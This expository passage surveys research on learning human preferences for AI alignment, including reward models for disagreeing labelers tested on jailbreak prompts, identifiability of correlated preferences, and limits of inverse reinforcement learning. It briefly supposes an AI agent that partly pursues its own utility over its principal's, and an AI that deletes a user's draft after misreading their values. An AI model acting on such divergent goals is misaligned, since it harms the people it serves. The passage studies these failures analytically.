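This assumes additive noise, with a separate amount for each option. Butler and colleagues' experiment with gambles was evidence against that assumption. A second version, the categorical model, learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

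The first test of the method used simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its number. Half the people valued each option from 0.8 upward at twice its number and the rest valued it at nothing, so its average utility still equaled its number. Option 0.9 would win only 50% of its comparisons, while option 0.79 would win 89%. A standard reward model's scores closely followed these win rates rather than the average utilities. The new method correctly gave the divisive options a wide range of scores.

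The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. In half of the data, labelers picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't told which instruction a labeler was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often it agreed with labelers about which response was more helpful.

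| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

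The cautious versions score each response at the first percentile of its range of scores. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, because the two sets of labels conflict, so it gets a low score. Without this step, the new models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement therefore came from penalizing disagreement, which the range of scores made possible. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would behave.

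The same caution could be harmful in other cases. Users differ widely in how much they value information about the Pell Grant, so a model that penalizes disagreement might score that information even lower than a standard model does.

A developer can also use the range of scores as a sign that a dataset mixes different objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. The mean and standard deviation version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version also gave its lowest figure, 0.41, for the combined data, but its figure for the harmlessness data alone was 0.53. A low figure is therefore hard to interpret without a similar dataset for comparison, especially since ordinary noise also lowers it.

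### Reasons to answer dishonestly

If pooled comparisons work like an election, labelers may have a reason to vote tactically. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank the answers A, B, C, but B comes first. If they all claim to prefer C to B, the total win rates become 110% for A, 100% for C and 90% for B, and A comes first. At least about two-thirds of them would have to lie to change the winner to A.

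The plan could also backfire. The other 45% rank A last, so they would rather have C than A. If a quarter of them responded by also picking C over B, C would come first, and the people who started lying would get the answer they like least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues took the point about misreporting from voting theory and did not test whether labelers misreport. A paid labeler who sees a random selection of pairs would find it hard to coordinate with others and has little to gain. An organized group rating answers on a public website would have a better chance of succeeding, particularly if its members could choose which answers to compare.

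### What pairs cannot reveal

Pooled pairwise comparisons can also hide systematic disagreement. Suppose that half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would in a population where all six possible rankings are equally common. An analyst with unlimited pairwise choices could not tell the two populations apart, but asking people to pick the best of the three would distinguish them.

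| | Polarized population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 50% each | 50% each |
| A is best of three | 50% | 33% |
| B is best of three | 0% | 33% |
| C is best of three | 50% | 33% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pairs would give all three answers the same score. The usual extension of the model to larger sets would then predict that a third of people name B as the best, which is wrong for the polarized population.

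In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. In their model, utilities vary across people according to a normal distribution, and a person who likes one option may be more likely to like another. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* gives the example of a voter who favors gun control and is therefore more likely to favor government-sponsored child care. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. Pairwise and best-of-three choices together are enough to determine the right combination. The team presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026.

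Only differences in utility affect choices, and their scale is arbitrary, so a model of three options has four numbers to estimate, two for the averages and two for the spread and correlations. Comparing the options in pairs gives only three probabilities, which is too few to determine all four numbers. Asking people to choose the best of the three gives two more probabilities.

Raheja and Pochhi cite a similar finding, that an analyst cannot identify different types of labelers from pairwise comparisons. But both results concern comparisons that the analyst cannot link to a person. In the polarized population, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, while in the mixed population only a third do. A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can therefore learn about correlations from pairwise comparisons, although noise in each person's answers would make the two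 populations harder to tell apart.

### How much best-of-three data helps

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' estimator starts with three options at a time. It uses the pairwise probabilities to find how large the average gap between each pair is compared with the gap's spread, and the probabilities of full rankings to find how the gaps vary together. This determines the averages and correlations for the three options, except for their scale. A pair's spread must be the same in every set of three that includes the pair, so the estimator can put all the sets on one scale and combine them.

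The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can make it grow much more slowly. But their guarantee also depends on γ, the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. The number of answers it requires is proportional to 1/γ²⁴, so halving γ multiplies that number by almost 17 million. The estimator may need far fewer answers in practice, but the guarantee is no use for planning a dataset. In their experiments, the researchers fitted the model by maximum likelihood instead of using this estimator.

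The tests used simulated data as well as people's ratings of jokes and movies and rankings of sushi. Each model was given a person's ranking of four items and had to predict which of two others the person would prefer. With simulated data in which all options were equally popular but strongly correlated, the model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the same model fitted to pairs did no better than guessing. The gains were much smaller with real data.

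| Data | Standard model without correlations | Correlated model, pairs | Correlated model, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Sushi, everyone ranked the same items | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Netflix, most-rated movies | 61% | 56% | 61% |

On all the real datasets, best-of-three data improved the correlated model by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it was hardly ever better than the standard model, which ignores correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these datasets are much more popular than others, so popularity alone predicts most choices. The correlated model does worst with pairs, probably because it finds correlations that don't exist.

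Correlations matter more for choosing a set of options than for predicting a single choice. When used to choose the best two-item sushi menu, the standard model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model picked ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others hate, and more people found their favorite on that menu. A developer who shows users several answers at once might benefit in the same way. However, none of the data involved AI outputs, and asking for the best of three would require labelers to read a third answer each time.

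### An AI agent as a mixture

The problem of separating two sets of preferences in pooled choices also arises when an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models such an agent as following its principal, the person it acts for, with probability α and its own utility the rest of the time. If u(x) is the weight the principal gives to option x, and v(x) is the agent's own weight, the probability that the agent picks x from a menu is

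α × u(x) ÷ (sum of u over the menu) + (1 − α) × v(x) ÷ (sum of v over the menu).

Each part of the formula is Luce's rule. The same formula describes a crowd in which a share α of people have weights u and the rest have weights v.

Suleymanov calls α compliance and the similarity between u and v alignment. It matters which of the two explains an agent's good behavior. If a fully compliant agent's utility is very different from its principal's, a small fall in compliance could do the principal a lot of harm, whereas compliance makes no difference if the two utilities match.

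In one of Suleymanov's examples, the principal gives x, y and z weights in the ratio 3:2:1. The agent picks each of them a third of the time, so it seems to be indifferent. But when only x and y are available, it picks x 7 times in 15. Under Luce's rule, the odds between x and y would not depend on whether z was available, so the shift shows that the agent is mixing two sets of preferences. Write a for the agent's choice probabilities, h for the principal's, S for the menu of three and T for the menu of x and y. Then

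α = [a(x,S) a(y,T) − a(y,S) a(x,T)] ÷ [a(x,S) h(y,T) − a(y,S) h(x,T) + h(x,S) a(y,T) − h(y,S) a(x,T)].

Here this gives 1/45 divided by 2/45, or one half. Subtracting the principal's half from the agent's choices leaves weights in the ratio 1:2:3, the reverse of the principal's. The agent looked indifferent only because it followed two opposite rankings equally often.

An analyst who can observe both the agent's and the principal's choices can recover α and both utilities whenever the choices differ. If the choices are identical, the analyst cannot tell whether the agent is fully compliant or fully aligned.

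With only the agent's choices, the analyst needs at least four options and odds that shift between menus. Even then, except in special cases, the analyst can recover the two utilities but can't tell which one is the principal's. The data would be the same if the two utilities were swapped and the agent followed its principal 25% of the time instead of 75%. The analyst can still measure how far apart the utilities are, but has to assume or find out separately whether the agent mostly follows its principal.

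These results are purely theoretical and assume that both sets of choices follow Luce's rule exactly. Picking at random from a menu is the same as following Luce's rule with equal weights. An agent that shares its principal's preferences but trembles, picking at random 10% of the time, would therefore appear to be 90% compliant and indifferent between all the options in its own preferences. The choices alone are not enough to tell whether this indifference is real or the result of random errors.

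## Deciding which choices are mistakes

In Suleymanov's model, an analyst can recover both sets of preferences behind an agent's choices and still not know which set is the principal's. A person's own choices can leave a similar doubt. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

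Suppose that someone is offered $10 more for waiting one more day. Nine times in ten, they take the smaller payment if it is available today, but wait for the larger one if both payments are far off. A Bradley-Terry model that discounts every day of waiting at the same rate has to predict nearly the same behavior in both situations. Its best fit has the person waiting about half the time in each, even though their choices are very predictable. An analyst can correct the predictions by adding a bonus for money that arrives today. But the model still doesn't show whether the bonus is part of what the person wants or a temptation they would like help resisting. An AI system managing their savings should act differently in the two cases.

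When analysts call part of someone's behavior noise, bias or error, they are deciding that it should not count as evidence of what the person wants. A model can predict someone's choices well and still not help analysts decide which ones are mistakes.

### One behavior, opposite rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function, the score they are trying to maximize, by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts.

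Many combinations fit the same actions. Take the person who picks a sure $5 over a coin toss for $16 seven times in ten.

| What the person values | How they act |
|---|---|
| The $5 more than the toss | They usually pick what they value more |
| The toss more than the $5 | They usually pick what they value less |
| Both equally, or neither | They follow a fixed rule that picks the $5 seven times in ten |

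In the logistic model, the choice probability depends only on λ multiplied by the utility gap, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probability unchanged. Analysts rule out the reversed reward by assuming that λ is positive, which means that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

More data would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly that behavior. Without some assumption about the planner, an AI system trying to serve the person therefore has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behavior.

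Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits has to generate the person's behavior, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. But a few extra lines turn that program into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. These empty explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behavior.

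A realistic account of a person would probably need a longer program. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, supported by the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe for separating preferences from irrationality. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. (The argument does assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer happens to be very short.)

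"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice might call his bet because she trusts the odds, expects to win and wants the money, or because she trusts his confidence, expects to lose and wants to flatter him. The observer could tell which by asking her who she thinks has the better hand, provided that she answers honestly. But her answer is also behavior, and treating it as honest is another assumption about how she acts on her goals. Examining her brain would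 raise a similar problem, because the observer would have to know what its signals represent.

This is a strong argument that we need assumptions to infer values from behavior, but a weak argument that we can't infer them at all, because nobody seriously believes that people try to get what they like least. Milder assumptions are harder to settle, such as whether someone who keeps taking the $100 today is impatient or weak-willed.

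### How people read each other's choices

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. According to research summarized in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children recognize by around 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. *The Child as Econometrician* uses a choice model from economics to explain how children learn about those preferences.

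*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested the same idea on adults. In the study, 85 students saw 47 choices by imaginary people, each between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks, and ranked them by how strongly they suggested a liking for candy X or a tolerance for shock X. Someone who takes X alone over four other single candies probably likes X, but someone who takes a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy may just want more candy.

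The researchers' model assumes that people choose by the logistic rule. It starts with a range of possible utilities for each item and gives more weight to those that would have made the observed choice likely. Without being fitted to the students' answers, the model ranked the choices in a way that correlated with their rankings at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. A normal curve did about as well as the logistic one. The students seemed to reason backward from how people choose, but the results don't show that they had any particular curve in mind.

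In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choice records and treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference than a single choice. Repetition would add nothing if people always picked what they liked best, so participants evidently expected others to choose what they like usually, but not always.

Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) report in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that observers can also learn preferences just from how fast others decide.

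Jern and colleagues' model worked less well for shocks. A rule based on a single feature of each choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, described 21 of the 39 remaining participants in that group better than the full model did. The choosers were imaginary, so the experiments could not test whether anyone's inferences were correct. They show that people share an assumption much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, but that shared assumption could be wrong.

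### When the assumption about people is wrong

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually make this assumption, which they call Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows if the person acts optimally from then on. For a single choice between two outputs, with nothing to follow, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Boltzmann rationality allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

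Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. For example, an observer that wrongly assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

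The size of the distortion depends on how the person errs. Suppose that someone can reach a prize worth 4 points by walking past a hole, and that falling in costs 10 points and wins nothing. The real chance of falling is one half, but the person thinks it is one in ten. They expect to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points, so they usually go. An observer who assumes that they know the real odds will infer that

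½ × prize > ½ × 10,

and so that the prize is worth more than 10 points, at least two and a half times its true value. Watching the person make the trip a thousand times would only make the observer more certain. Random slips would average out, but this error happens on every trip.

A bias can even be useful if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so their move doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is optimistic can infer the preference from their direction.

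Observers therefore need a good model of the bias. One of the two main approaches is to write the model down in advance, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did for people who have false beliefs, plan poorly or change their minds as a reward gets closer. Their method infers the preferences and the bias together, but it only covers biases that someone has thought to include.

Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid of good and bad squares. Some were impatient, some misjudged risks, and some could only see rewards close by. A neural network served as the planner. In one version, the researchers trained it on tasks with known rewards until it reproduced the simulated person's moves. They then held the network fixed and searched for rewards that would explain the person's moves on new tasks. In another version,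 they knew none of the rewards and instead kept the planner close to optimal to avoid inferring a reversed reward.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was an imprecise planner even when it had learned the right bias, and this reduced accuracy far more than the learning improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. This 2019 result reflects the networks of the time as much as the idea, since Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve with better planners. They recommended a middle course, using what psychologists know about biases to limit what the system has to learn from data.

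### Varied choices and lost welfare

Economists who use choices to judge what would make people better off must also decide which choices are mistakes. If someone picks the $5 in seven of ten repetitions, the other three choices may be mistakes. But if the person wants variety, they would be better off with a mixture than with the $5 every time.

Many of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants said they had varied their answers on purpose when asked the same question three times in a row. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, notes that 90% of participants varied their answers when the repetitions were spread out. Adeney then tested whether people who mix want the mixture. In the first part of an online experiment with 900 participants, people divided a weight between two gambles, A and B. Someone who put 70% on A and 30% on B would play A with a 70% chance and B otherwise. In the second part,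 they divided a weight between one of the original gambles and the mixture they had made.

A person who chose the mixture because they liked it best should now put all the weight on it. (Adeney also counted a weight of 90%.) A person who prefers A, and whose weights reflect how often they would pick each gamble, should put more than half on A, because A is also better than a mixture of A and B.

Participants could skip the first part and accept an undisclosed substitute, and they did so for 10% to 15% of the questions. In about half of the remaining answers, they put everything on one gamble. Of the answers that mixed gambles, between 75% and 80% fitted noisy choice and under 15% fitted a real taste for mixtures. Weights set at random would have fitted noisy choice less often and a taste for mixtures more often.

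Adeney also cites an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which people could mix two sums of money. More than 70% of the mixtures they made gave some chance to the smaller sum. It is hard to see why anyone would want that, so the experiment gives more reason to doubt that people who mix options prefer the mixture. Adeney's result doesn't contradict the people who said they varied their answers on purpose, since someone might enjoy varying their answers across a long session without wanting a gamble that mixes the options. But Adeney's result suggests that giving people their most frequent choice would usually serve them better than giving them a mixture in the same proportions.

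But "noisy choice" in Adeney's sense includes the random preference model, in which nobody makes an error. In *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, Monroe (2018) argues that this model cannot support coherent statements about welfare, while models with random errors or trembles can.

Additive noise and random preference both fit the 70% rate of choosing the $5 over the coin toss, but they have different implications for whether the person needs any help. Under additive noise with the square-root curve, the toss is worth $4 to the person, so they lose $1 of value whenever they pick it. They do so three times in ten, for an average loss of 30 cents per question. Under random preference, they pick the toss only when they value it at more than $5, so they lose nothing.

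The random preference model gives an analyst no reason to treat the middle utility function as the person's real one and count departures from it as losses. If the person's caution varies because their circumstances do, overruling their choices on a cautious day would make them worse off. Monroe's objection is therefore a good reason not to use random preference alone to measure losses from error, but it is not evidence that people's choices contain errors.

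Monroe also calculated how much welfare simulated people would lose through choice errors. The parts of the model that describe noise tended to affect the estimates more than the preferences did. In a population where some people follow expected utility and others rank-dependent utility, assuming that everyone follows rank-dependent utility gave more accurate welfare estimates on average than first trying to sort people into the two groups. Sorting errors were common and harmful enough to outweigh the benefit of using the right theory for each person.

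### Three tests that disagree

An economist can look for direct signs that a choice was a mistake, instead of relying on a noise model. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and goals, who could always find the best option, would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but some improvable choices are not mistakes. For example, a person who uses a rule of thumb may lose a little on each choice but save enough effort to make the rule worthwhile.

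The most established method is to check whether people understood the options and exclude choices made under a misunderstanding. A second is to ask people how confident they are and treat low confidence as a sign that a choice may be a mistake. A third is to look for the same pattern in a similar task that has a right answer. For example, people who choose between a sure $22 and an 80% chance of $30 could also choose between $22 and 80% of $30, both for certain. Taking the $22 is then a mistake, because 80% of $30 is $24. If people make that mistake as often as they avoid the gamble, their apparent dislike of risk may be trouble with the arithmetic.

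Bernheim and colleagues applied the methods to the common ratio effect and to small-stakes risk aversion, which means turning down small gambles that pay more on average than the safe option.

| Method | Sign that a choice is improvable | What it implied about the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | The person misunderstood the options | The patterns are not due to improvable choices |
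| Asking about confidence | The person felt unsure | People who don't show the patterns are choosing badly |
| Matching patterns | The same pattern appears where it is clearly an error | The patterns are due to improvable choices |

An economist could therefore use these methods to defend ordinary caution, to dismiss it as error, or to conclude that people should be more cautious than they are.

Each method has a weakness that helps explain the conflict. In the tasks with right answers, where Bernheim and colleagues could identify bad choices objectively, checks of understanding missed a substantial share of them. The checks probably miss more when people choose between real gambles, so passing the check is not strong evidence that a choice was good.

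People often reported low confidence for reasons unrelated to choosing badly. They said the gamble might not pay off, the options seemed almost equally good, or they saw no clear standard for deciding. An AI developer who discards comparisons that labelers mark as uncertain would face the same problem, because many of those comparisons would be close calls. The developer would lose the data that show how small the differences between options are.

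Many people mistakenly treated the tasks with certain payments as if they involved risk, so they made the same choices as they did with gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues highlighted the absence of risk, or looked only at people who had understood it, both patterns became much weaker in the risk-free tasks but stayed strong in the real gambles. Further tests traced what remained of the patterns in the risk-free tasks to causes that don't imply anything wrong with the choices between gambles.

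This is good evidence against using the confidence and matching methods in their current form. Checks of understanding are therefore the safest of the three, particularly for anyone who wants grounds to overrule a person's choice, because wrongly calling a good choice improvable is then worse than missing a bad one. But the checks detect only misunderstandings the analyst thought to ask about. And if someone understands the options and picks the one that best serves their goals, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove the person should have had different goals.

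### Modeling how people decide

Some researchers try to separate preferences from errors by modeling the thinking that leads to a choice. They base the form of the model on psychology and learn the details from data, which is close to the middle course that Shah and colleagues recommended.

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) uses the theory of computational rationality, which says that people choose as well as their limited minds allow. It gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people pick Paris and 30% pick London. The organizer then adds a trip to London without coffee, and the share picking London with coffee rises to 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an extra option should never increase the share of an existing one.

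De Peuter and colleagues model a person as having a rough impression of how good each option is and comparing the options feature by feature, occasionally getting a comparison wrong. The person picks the option with the highest expected utility given everything they have noticed. Someone who finds Paris and London hard to compare can still see that London with coffee beats London without it. This is slight evidence that London with coffee is a good option, so their estimate of its value rises, but their underlying utilities stay the same. Calculating these estimates exactly takes too long for practical use, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them.

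They compared their model with Bradley-Terry on four sets of human choices. They also tested a statistical model in which the weight on each feature shifts with the average features of the available options, and a combination of that model and their own. The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Choices between | Bradley-Terry | Shifting weights | Computational rationality | Combination |
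|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

Computational rationality improved on Bradley-Terry by about 6% for hotels and 3% for properties, where researchers had designed the questions to make added options matter, and by between 1% and 2% for the other two datasets. The voting district data is the most similar to AI training data, because people compared the districts in pairs. On that data, the shifting weights did better than computational rationality alone.

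The fit also doesn't establish how the added option affects people. Under computational rationality, this effect is a by-product of uncertainty about fixed preferences. An analyst who used the shifting weights could instead say that what people care about changes with the menu. De Peuter and colleagues assume fixed preferences before fitting anything. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs one of this kind.

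*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) aims to model people's reasons as well as their choices, using hypothetical decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. In the model, a person first simplifies each feature, for instance by noting only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. The person then combines the simplified features, and a Bradley-Terry rule turns the result into a choice probability.

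They derive this form from the conditions that the order of the two patients should not matter and that the probability of choosing A over C should follow from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. With some technical conditions, this gives an additive noise model, in which each patient has a score. If the effect of changing two features also follows from the effects of changing each one, the score is a sum with one term per feature. Cousins and colleagues let one feature alter how the person treats the others. They describe the conditions as an ideal that real people sometimes violate. The evidence from gambles suggests one such violation, because if noise varies from pair to pair, the probability for A over C would no longer follow from the other two.

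The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 15 participants in one study and 40 in another, and tested it on choices left out of the fitting. They did the same for five simulated people who followed rules that real participants had described in interviews.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model with fixed weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
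| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than a logistic model that gives each feature a fixed weight, but it revealed more about how a person decides. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly counted, and that the years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients without dependents. The logistic model also showed that past crimes hardly counted, but it missed the other two details. It was 76% accurate for this person, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. However, the researchers could confirm the rules that the two-stage model found only for the simulated people, whose actual rules they had written themselves.

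Once a developer knows the rule, someone still has to decide whether an AI system should follow it. Ignoring the number of dependents might be a considered moral view or a shortcut the participant took on the fortieth question of a long session. Cousins and colleagues say that a system should not copy habits caused by fatigue or by the wording of a question, and they suggest replacing such a rule with one the person specifies.

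A developer could show people their own rules and ask which ones they stand by. This would provide evidence that choices alone cannot, but the answers may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.
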